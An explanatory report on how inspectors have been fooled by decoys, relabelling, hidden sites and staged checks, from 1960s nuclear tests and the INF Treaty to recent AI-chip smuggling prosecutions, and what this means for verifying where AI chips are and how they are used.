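# Decoys and spoofing in past inspection regimes and what they imply for compute verification

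## What must be verified about AI chips, and how can inspectors be deceived?

Compute verification means checking claims about where AI chips are, who controls them and what those people do with them. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Manufacturers mount several of these chips in a server, and data centres house thousands of servers and supply them with power, cooling and network links. A cluster is a set of AI chips under one owner's control. A data centre may hold several clusters, and one cluster may extend over several sites, so counting buildings is a poor way to measure computing power.

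Arms inspectors, nuclear safeguards staff and export-control officers have decades of experience with people who fake, hide or misdescribe equipment. Inspecting AI chips is a newer task of the same kind, and researchers disagree about how much of that experience applies.

Governments have two reasons to want the information, the first of which is military. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, argues in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that a rival with enough computing power could train and run models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The Chinese military appears to want these chips. Units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and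 design war games tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips both before and after the controls began, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026).

The other reason is that states may one day want to limit AI development by agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a state will hesitate to restrain itself if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. They propose accounting for chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or stored data and algorithms, which take up too little space to find. They confine the task to large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for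 secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. A chip in a crate has no comparable signature, so inspectors have to rely more on labels, paperwork and electronic signals, all of which someone can alter.

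### Smugglers and states

In export control, the seller's government checks buyers, some of whom may be smugglers, after the goods have gone abroad and often changed hands several times. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale, he says, is an opportunity for diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user, place or purpose. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

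The main form of physical access is the end-use check, a visit by officials to confirm that exported goods are with the declared user and serve the declared purpose. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. An analyst picks a shipment that looks risky and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then visits, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings: favourable, unfavourable (there are signs of a violation) or unverified (the officer could not complete the check). In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. A favourable rating depends on what the officer saw, so a user who staged the visit well would also receive one.

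These visits are also few. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries for every kind of controlled export, not only chips. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped.

The bigger limitation is that the officer needs the host government's cooperation. Before a policy change in October 2022, China had not allowed a check in over two years, according to a Commerce official cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Under the new policy, set out in BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a firm whose government keeps blocking a check can end up on the Entity List, which bars it from buying controlled American goods without a licence, even if the obstruction is outside the firm's control. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the following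 year. The seller's government can therefore gain some access by threatening to withhold future sales, but it has no right of entry, so it could lose that access if the buyer no longer needs those sales.

A treaty works differently because the inspected party has agreed to be inspected. Computer scientists call the inspected party the prover and the inspector the verifier. The prover declares what it holds, where, and for what purpose, and the verifier checks that declaration with whatever access the treaty grants. Nuclear safeguards are the most developed example. Under an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have accepted, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and can ask to visit other places. In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA used this kind of access at three locations that Iran had never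 declared and found man-made uranium particles at each.

No treaty yet gives inspectors comparable rights over AI chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of their proposal adds that inspectors could examine the chips for tampering. All this could start with existing technology, given the political will.

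Treaty inspectors would have better access than export officers, but they would also face a more capable opponent. In at least some countries, a smuggling ring has to hide from its own customs service as well as from the Americans. A government that cheats controls the customs service, and it can order companies to cooperate, put up buildings under military guard and pay for laboratory work on defeating a chip's security features. However, the government's consent to inspections gives the verifier one advantage. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat non-cooperation as a violation in its own right, whereas a blocked end-use check may reveal nothing about the company that the officer meant to visit.

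In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) sees export enforcement as a way to test methods that a later agreement could adopt. A method that works against smugglers would still need testing against a state.

### Six claims and six deceptions

Avellar divides verification into three parts: where the chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. This division suits an exporter who knows what left the warehouse. An inspector in the field must also establish more basic facts, namely that the object in the rack is a working chip, that it is the chip on the paperwork, and that there are no others. Inspectors can be deceived about each of these six claims.

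| Claim | Deception | An instance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The item is real | Decoy, or dummy: a fake item presented so that inspectors count it as real | American troops in 1944 set out inflatable tanks to mislead German observers |
| It is the item named | Relabelling: changing the marks on an item so that it passes for another | Iran's state shipping line renamed many of its ships after US sanctions in 2008 |
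| It is where the declaration puts it | False location, often by spoofing: feeding a false signal to a monitoring system | Crews of tankers carrying sanctioned oil have transmitted false positions |
| Nothing is missing | Hidden stock, or an undeclared site: a facility left out of the declaration | Iraq ran a covert nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991 |
| The named user controls it | Shell end user: a company named as the final user that in fact passes the goods on | US prosecutors allege a plot to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through cut-out companies, according to BIS |
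| It does what its owner declared | Cover story: a false account of the purpose | The Soviet Union ran biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian agency |

In practice, the deceptions support one another. A dummy usually fills the gap left when someone has taken the real item elsewhere, which is the purpose American prosecutors ascribe to dummy servers in a recent smuggling case. Nuclear inspectors also look for "borrowing", in which an operator who has diverted material brings in similar material from another facility for the day of the inspection. Because the borrowed material is genuine, testing whether it is real will not reveal that it has been shown at two sites on different days. Borrowed chips would raise the same difficulty unless the inspector could tell one chip from another or visit both sites at once.

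A shell end user can also be an operating business. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. An inspector who checked only whether the buyer was a real business might have missed the diversion.

The last two claims in the table are harder to verify by inspecting hardware. An opinion piece, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American firm or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. I think the title goes too far, since it is still quite useful to know that a chip has left Singapore, but the example is sound. Customers can rent computing power over the internet, so a chip can stay where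 its owner declared it while the people who benefit from it are in another country. BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Online retailers' recommendation systems are exempt, so an official enforcing the rule may have to find out both who the customer is and what they are computing.

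How much protection does a set of checks give when they differ in quality? Baker and colleagues reason that a cheat who knows the system will go where the risk is lowest. Call the detection probability for a given deception *p*: the chance that an inspection finds at least one violation if violations of a stated size exist. With six deceptions to choose from, the detection probability of the whole regime is roughly the smallest of the six:

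*P* ≈ min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*₆)

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would catch a dummy nine times in ten but a hidden site only one time in five. A well-informed cheat builds the hidden site, so the regime's detection probability is about 20 per cent, and better dummy detection would not raise it. The least detectable route sets the regime's detection probability only approximately, because that route may be too expensive to take, and because a cheat may commit several small violations of different kinds, each below the size that inspectors look for. To deal with these small violations, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation that the treaty is meant to prevent.

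### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Five of the claims in the table are mostly about correctness, and the claim that nothing is missing is about completeness.

If a state declares 40,000 AI chips in four data centres, inspectors can check the declaration's correctness by drawing a sample from the list and visiting the four addresses to see whether the chips are there. The chips may be fakes, but the inspectors know where to look and can calculate how large a sample they need. To check completeness, they must satisfy themselves that there is no fifth data centre, and they have no list to sample from. If they search a suspicious warehouse and find it empty, they have learned only about that warehouse. Feldgoise describes the same difficulty with smuggling estimates, which rest on the cases that investigators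 happened to detect, so nobody knows whether the hidden part is 50 or 90 per cent of the total.

A state's declaration of its computers can truthfully list every chip and still be incomplete, because it can omit some of what the chips were used for. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared clusters from undeclared uses of declared clusters. Inspectors would therefore need to account for how the chips' time was used, as well as for the chips themselves.

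Nuclear inspectors took decades to address the completeness problem. The first IAEA safeguards, in the 1960s, were meant to assure exporters that the particular material or equipment they had sold stayed in peaceful use, which is close to what an end-use check does now. Completeness hardly arose, because, as *IAEA safeguards and detection of undeclared nuclear activities*, a conference paper from the Netherlands Energy Research Foundation, observes, it becomes an issue only when safeguards cover everything a state has. The Non-Proliferation Treaty introduced such safeguards, but for two decades inspectors still largely checked what states had declared. Richard Hooper, who managed the later reforms, recalled in a 2003 article for the IAEA a "tacit assumption that the initial report was complete".

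Iraq ended that assumption. According to a Department of Energy chronology (2021), the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997. Baker's review found that the older system had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the strengthened one has no known major failure, although a site that was never discovered would not appear in the record.

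Even with the wider access, inspectors often cannot confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material. During 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them, but for 61 it could reach that conclusion only about declared material.

Inspectors look for inconsistencies instead of searching everywhere. They compare a state's imports, production and stocks with what its declared programme would need, read operating histories, take environmental samples and follow up whatever does not fit. The first method suits the chip trade because a small number of factories make the advanced chips. If inspectors could see the factories' records, they could compare total output with the sum of all declarations. A shortfall in the declarations would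 show that chips were missing, but not where they were.

The arithmetic depends on a correct opening balance, and the nuclear experience is least reassuring on this point. Hooper judged that inspectors cannot establish that a first declaration is complete without a high level of cooperation, sometimes including access to people and places that the state is not legally required to provide. South Africa, which had dismantled its weapons before joining the treaty, cooperated in this way through a long and difficult process, and the inspectors succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first but stopped as discrepancies surfaced, and in 2003 the IAEA still could not draw any conclusion about its initial report. A first declaration of AI chips would have to cover machines that smugglers have already moved under false paperwork, in quantities that outsiders can only estimate.

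## How have AI chip inspections been deceived so far?

The fullest public account of a staged AI chip inspection comes from a criminal case in New York. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors accuse all three of conspiring to send servers to China without the licence US law requires. Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and no jury has heard the evidence, so the details below are allegations.

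### The dummy servers

Prosecutors say in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the case, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. They identify the company only as Company-1, and Asia Times reports that it is in Thailand. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to buyers in China. To get the orders approved, the defendants and Company-1's executives gave Supermicro false records that named Company-1 as the end user.

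Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The department does not explain the rush, but on 13 May, according to Asia Times, BIS withdrew the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule and issued new guidance that prohibited re-exporting advanced American chips to China.

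*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Supermicro's compliance team, the staff responsible for following export rules, put holds on shipments and started audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for so many servers. Prosecutors also say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access.

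By the time of Supermicro's audit in August 2025, the real servers had gone to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in their place, at the sites where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. The Justice Department published photographs of some of the replicas in a rented warehouse.

Some of the same dummies reappeared in December 2025 for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification, a type of end-use check. To prepare, Sun and another broker moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro packaging. The only tool prosecutors mention is a hair dryer. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Asia Times dates this work to the August audit, but prosecutors tie it to the Commerce inspection.

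### What the checks tested

Supermicro's review of the orders relied on paperwork from the people under review. The false end-user records and leases were consistent with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the lie. Even a genuine lease shows only that a firm has the right to use a building. Evidence from someone with no stake in the sale, such as an electricity supplier, would have been harder to fake.

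In the August audit, someone at least saw the equipment in person. An auditor in the warehouse could count the machines, compare their shape and packaging with the real product, and read the labels. The dummies could pass all of these checks. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the fraud, but prosecutors mention no such test. The warehouse setting also helped the deception, because nobody expects a boxed server with no power or network connection to be running. A more suspicious auditor might have asked why a customer would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on servers and leave them in boxes.

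If the allegation about the "friendly" auditor is true, better tests would have helped little, because an auditor who wants the customer to pass can skip them. Liaw, who could press for the release of shipments, was also the executive in charge of business development and so had a direct interest in the sales.

Supermicro's controls had drawn warnings before. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, recalls that Liaw resigned from all posts in 2018 after an internal investigation related to the company's accounting, and rejoined the board in December 2023. Ernst & Young resigned as Supermicro's auditor in October 2024, saying that it could no longer rely on what management told it, although a special committee later found no evidence of fraud or misconduct. These disputes were about accounts, not exports, but any plan to verify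 chips by comparing declarations with manufacturers' records has to consider who keeps those records and what they stand to gain. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

It is less clear what the Commerce officers tested. The preparations suggest that Sun expected them to look at boxes, labels and serial numbers. The Justice Department describes "an attempt to pass" the inspection but does not say whether it succeeded. The dummies had probably passed the August audit, since the defendants are unlikely to have reused replicas that it had exposed.

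### How the scheme came to light

The announcement of the charges does not explain what first made investigators suspicious. The evidence it describes includes surveillance footage and the contents of encrypted messages about order sizes, destinations in China and ways to hide the scheme. An inspector who only counted servers would not have obtained either. Fortune (2026) quotes the view that Supermicro's compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. This is a little unfair to the staff who held shipments and began audits, since they noticed that something was odd but could not prove it.

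Investigators were also interested in the customers. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, a new version of the charges, against Liaw, Chang and a third defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), they allege that the group diverted servers for buyers including Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, and its customers. Five days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told senators that he first learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). American officials were therefore looking at one of the alleged customers well before the Commerce inspection of December 2025. That investigation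 may have led them to Company-1, in which case the officers who visited the warehouse might have known what to expect. It may equally have been separate. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026). The obstruction count was not among the charges announced in March. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027 and that Chang had not appeared in court by October. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after a defence lawyer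 disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a conspiracy to divert servers, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

### Relabelled chips

In an earlier case, smugglers allegedly disguised valuable chips as ordinary parts, the reverse of using a dummy to make a worthless object look valuable. The Justice Department announced the prosecution in December 2025 under the name Operation Gatekeeper.

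According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a smuggling network obtained Nvidia GPUs through straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. These buyers claimed the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. The GPUs then went to several American warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The shipping and export papers classified the goods as generic computer parts.

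One participant, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 together with a Houston company, Hao Global. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which were among its most advanced. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a large Chinese IT firm. The Wire China reports that both have pleaded not guilty.

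The new labels matched the false export papers, so an official who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. The chips were real, and a specialist who examined one could presumably have identified it. The smugglers seem to have arranged their own inspections. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to instruct them not to say that the goods were going to China. If so, the people paying for the chips did not rely on the labels.

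Federal authorities detained some of the goods, and Yuan allegedly discussed what story might get them released. In all, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The department does not say what prompted the detention, but it must have helped that the relabelling took place in American warehouses, where investigators could seize goods and arrest people. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise points out that most AI chips come from factories outside the United States, which makes it much harder for American police to notice a diversion or step in. Company-1's warehouse, also outside the United States, was a more typical setting.

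In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle restricted chips out of the United States. Asia Times reports that the alleged route ran from the United States through Taiwan and then Thailand to Hong Kong and mainland China. Each customs office on such a route sees a shipment to the next stop, which may be legal on paper. Company-1's servers took a similar path, though prosecutors did not say whether the cases were linked.

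Shao allegedly ordered the servers through companies he controlled to conceal that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

Teng Honghou, a Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times, sees a progression in these methods. Early smugglers carried chips across borders. Later networks used shell companies to buy and relabel hardware, and more recent ones have added warehouses in Southeast Asia where the goods can stop for inspection. A few prosecutions cannot establish a trend, but the warehouses are worrying for inspectors because they suggest that smugglers now plan for inspections.

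### How many chips have escaped?

Indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, Feldgoise says. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 chips in two years is far larger than any single case, and Tavenner attributes it only to "one estimate". Feldgoise says that Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have both used statistical models to estimate the total volume of smuggling from the reported schemes.

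The result depends heavily on the hidden share. If the known schemes moved *D* chips, and a share *h* of all smuggled chips has escaped detection, the total is

*T* = *D* / (1 − *h*)

Feldgoise's two possible shares for hidden smuggling give totals that differ by a factor of five. For example, if the known schemes moved 90,000 chips, the total would be 180,000 with half of all smuggling hidden and 900,000 with 90 per cent hidden.

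The prosecuted cases vary greatly in size. The chips that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company cost roughly $37,500 each. At that price, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would buy about 67,000 chips, or 15 per cent of the estimated 450,000. The true number is probably lower, since the price of a server covers more than its AI chips. The $160 million in the Gatekeeper case would buy only about 4,300. One very large scheme can therefore dominate the known total, and discovering another like it would raise it considerably.

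Detected cases give only a minimum count of chips, because undetected schemes are left out. Even that minimum should be read with care, because the Gatekeeper figure includes attempted exports and the $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought. The March announcement gave a separate figure for diverted goods, but only for the weeks in spring 2025.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. BIS finds its leads in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. A smuggler who places large orders with an American manufacturer is likely to leave traces in several of these, whereas a small reseller abroad may leave none. Buyers' records can reveal chips that enforcement missed. In March 2026, Reuters found procurement records showing that four Chinese universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips during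 the previous year, according to Asia Times. Two of the universities had ties to the Chinese military. The records did not make clear how the servers had reached China.

### What the manufacturer knew

In December 2025, Nvidia called reports of this type of smuggling "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. Sun allegedly prepared the dummies for the Commerce Department that same month. After the arrests in March 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that the company gave no service or support to diverted systems and that the enforcement mechanisms were "rigorous and effective".

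On 3 December 2026 Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee, saying with regret that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR describes this as the first time he had publicly acknowledged smuggling into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*) and said the company could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

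Senators disagreed about the reason for the earlier denials. In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Catherine Cortez Masto wondered whether the reason was wilful blindness or incompetence. The difference matters less to an inspector than to a prosecutor, because even an honest manufacturer cannot vouch for where its chips are if it loses track of them after the first sale, and a manufacturer that profits from the sales has little reason to look hard.

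Huang's testimony about Megaspeed shows that a supplier may be slow to act even when it has grounds for concern. He said that some time after he heard of the 2024 investigation, Nvidia learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, after the $510 million worth of servers had left for China. The list could not have stopped every later order, because Shao allegedly bought for Megaspeed under other companies' names.

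After Liaw's arrest, Warren and her Republican colleague Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to pause export licences for Nvidia's advanced chips to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia until officials had verified the end users in person. They also wanted future buyers to accept independent audits. Company-1 had already undergone an audit and a visit from officials. Further visits would offer more protection only if the customer had no say in choosing the inspectors and the inspectors could tell a working server from a replica in the right box.

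## Can inspectors tell a real item from a fake one?

The dummy servers in the Supermicro case could fool an inspector who looked at them without testing them. In 1967 American officials studied the same weakness in nuclear inspections by mixing fake weapons with real ones, sending in teams of inspectors and recording their mistakes.

The United States proposed to the Soviet Union that both countries destroy nuclear weapons under observation and transfer the uranium and plutonium to peaceful uses. Observers would want proof that the weapons were real, but the owner would want to reveal as little as possible about their design. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports that these aims conflicted badly.

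### Real and fake weapons

The exercise, Field Test FT-34, ran from June to October 1967 at four plants of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built America's nuclear weapons. The organisers used 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. They divided these into four identical batches of ten real weapons and eight fakes. The 26 inspectors were military officers, one of them retired, with some experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry. They worked in teams of two or four.

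A team had to call an item real unless it could give a reason for calling it fake. Its chance of finding a reason depended on its access. At the lowest level, inspectors weighed and measured the item from outside, while heavy tape covered its markings and access doors. At the second level, they could look through open doors and use a Geiger counter. The third level added cameras, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers, which help to identify radioactive materials, and the fourth added X-ray pictures.

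After the field work, five teams of specialists from AEC laboratories judged the same weapons from written information. They also considered a fifth level, complete access to the disassembly, which nobody had tried in the field. A separate group of anonymous experts scored how much the information from each level would be worth to a foreign government.

| Access | All calls correct | Fakes caught | Classified items revealed | Worth of the information (experts' score) |
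| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside only | 48% | 3% | 34 | 8.6 |
| Open doors, Geiger counter | 68% | 40% | 41 | 18.1 |
| Cameras, neutron and gamma instruments | 75% | 53% | 60 | 27.4 |
| X-ray pictures | 80% | 62% | 112 | 97.2 |
| Complete disassembly (on paper only) | 100% | 100% | Not counted | 445.2 |

The test's summary gives 49 per cent for the lowest level of field access and 81 per cent for the highest, each one percentage point higher than the detailed results in the table.

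Inspecting from outside, the teams classified 48 per cent of items correctly. They would have scored 56 per cent by calling every item real, because ten of the 18 items in a batch were real. They missed nearly all the fakes and rejected 15 per cent of the real weapons. With X-rays, they still rejected 5 per cent of the real weapons. Under a treaty, each of these false alarms could lead to an accusation against a state that had done nothing wrong.

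The detection rates at higher access depend on how good the fakes were. The designers made three of the four types to be caught at successively higher levels of access. They expected the fourth, based on the warhead section of the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass at every level. Inspectors should therefore have caught 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the fakes as their access rose. The results roughly matched this, except that X-rays did less well than the designers had hoped. A cheat with better fakes would presumably have done better at every level short of disassembly, so the 62 per cent can't be taken as the general success rate of X-rays.

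Adding people to a team helped less than giving inspectors more access. Four-person teams were right 73 per cent of the time and two-person teams 63 per cent, a difference the analysts considered unimportant. No team judged a whole batch correctly. The best team got 17 items right and the worst got seven.

### What accuracy cost

The inspectors became more accurate as the owner revealed more secrets, but some steps revealed far more than others. The table's totals include secrets that leaked during plant tours and the disposal of parts. Examining the weapons alone revealed two secrets at the lowest level, four at the next, six at the third and 58 once the inspectors had X-rays. Open doors and a Geiger counter raised the share of fakes caught by 37 percentage points and revealed two more secrets, whereas X-rays added nine points and revealed 52 more.

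Counting secrets can mislead, since one may matter more than 50 others. In the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written soon after the field work, staff warned that even a portable Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive design information, particularly about some thermonuclear weapons. The staff had doubted the test's value from the start, and their priority was protecting secrets, but the experts' scores partly support their warning. The experts rated the information at the second level about twice as valuable as at the first.

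Many of the leaks had little to do with the weapons on display. Inspectors deduced the dimensions of nuclear components from empty shipping containers, and one team picked up a tiny sample of material in a work area that revealed a classified fact when analysed. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built facility, with standard tools and carefully cleaned rooms, would cut the number of secrets revealed at the lowest level from 34 to one. At the highest level, it would cut the number only from 112 to 59, because X-rays would still reveal secrets in a better building.

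A data centre's owner could similarly limit what inspectors learn. An inspector counting servers may also see how the owner has connected and cooled them, which may be a trade secret even if the servers are ordinary commercial products. Screens and a separate test room would protect much of that without weakening the test of the server.

### Who controls the instruments?

The inspectors in FT-34 also had to check the uranium and plutonium that came out of the weapons. They did this in the plants' own laboratories, where the staff secretly falsified 187 of 504 sample operations. The inspectors caught seven of the 187, or about 4 per cent.

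Most of the seven detections were due to luck. In three cases the hosts' altered equipment malfunctioned. In another, a technician talked about the equipment in front of the inspectors without realising that his remarks mattered. Better qualifications made no difference. The organisers brought in three professional scientists from the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, and they caught none of the 12 evasions. They took longer over each sample than the officers did, partly because they were listing ways someone might deceive them.

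The agency nevertheless considered 4 per cent a substantial risk for the cheat. That is reasonable only if the cheat has to repeat the trick. If each attempt carried an independent 7-in-187 chance of discovery, the probability that inspectors would catch at least one of 20 attempts would be

1 − (180/187)²⁰ ≈ 0.53

In practice the hosts improved as the test went on, so they probably ran less risk of being caught in later attempts than this suggests. They made uranium samples appear to contain about 2 per cent more of the useful isotope, uranium-235, than they did. Specialists thought a host could exaggerate by about 5 per cent without being caught, but that skilled inspectors would probably notice a larger exaggeration.

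The agency recommended that inspectors analyse the material in a laboratory under their complete control. For AI chips, relying on the owner's software is like relying on the host's laboratory. A server can display the model, speed and memory of each chip inside it, but an inspector who reads these from the owner's screen is only seeing a more detailed version of the owner's declaration.

### One missile in another's canister

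FT-34 dealt with worthless objects that passed for weapons. Twenty years later, negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had to prevent one type of real missile from being passed off as another. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It remained in force until August 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*.

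The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight, and the Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of an American official history, US negotiators worried that an SS-20 could be hidden in an SS-25 canister. Inspectors could not tell which missile was inside by looking at the canister, and opening every one would have exposed a modern missile to the other side.

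The negotiators found a difference that inspectors could measure from outside. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so the two gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that neutron detection was the treaty's only verification measure that dealt with the nuclear components.

The inspectors first needed neutron readings from a genuine SS-25 for comparison. An American team took these benchmark readings at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed that December, sets out the method. The Soviet side presented nine SS-20 canisters and nine SS-25 canisters, and the Americans chose two of each type to measure. They then chose one of each type for the Soviet side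 to open, to confirm that it held the right missile. Without that step, the Soviet Union could have supplied a false benchmark, making every later comparison worthless.

During an inspection, the team chose up to ten points below the canister and measured up to four more along the top. If *b* is the benchmark at a given point and *m* is the new reading, the canister passed when

|*m* − *b*| ≤ 0.5*b*

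at every point. With a benchmark of 200, for instance, any reading from 100 to 300 would do. If even one reading fell outside its range, the Soviet side had to open the canister.

A tolerance of 50 per cent was enough because the inspectors only had to distinguish one warhead from three. They did not need to know exactly how many neutrons a Soviet warhead produced, and a tighter rule would have caused more false alarms. A false alarm also did less harm than in FT-34, because a strange reading led to another look at the missile, not an accusation of cheating. After all the measurements, the inspectors could choose one canister to open even if every reading was normal, so a cheat who had learned to imitate the neutron pattern could still have been caught if they chose the canister with the disguised missile.

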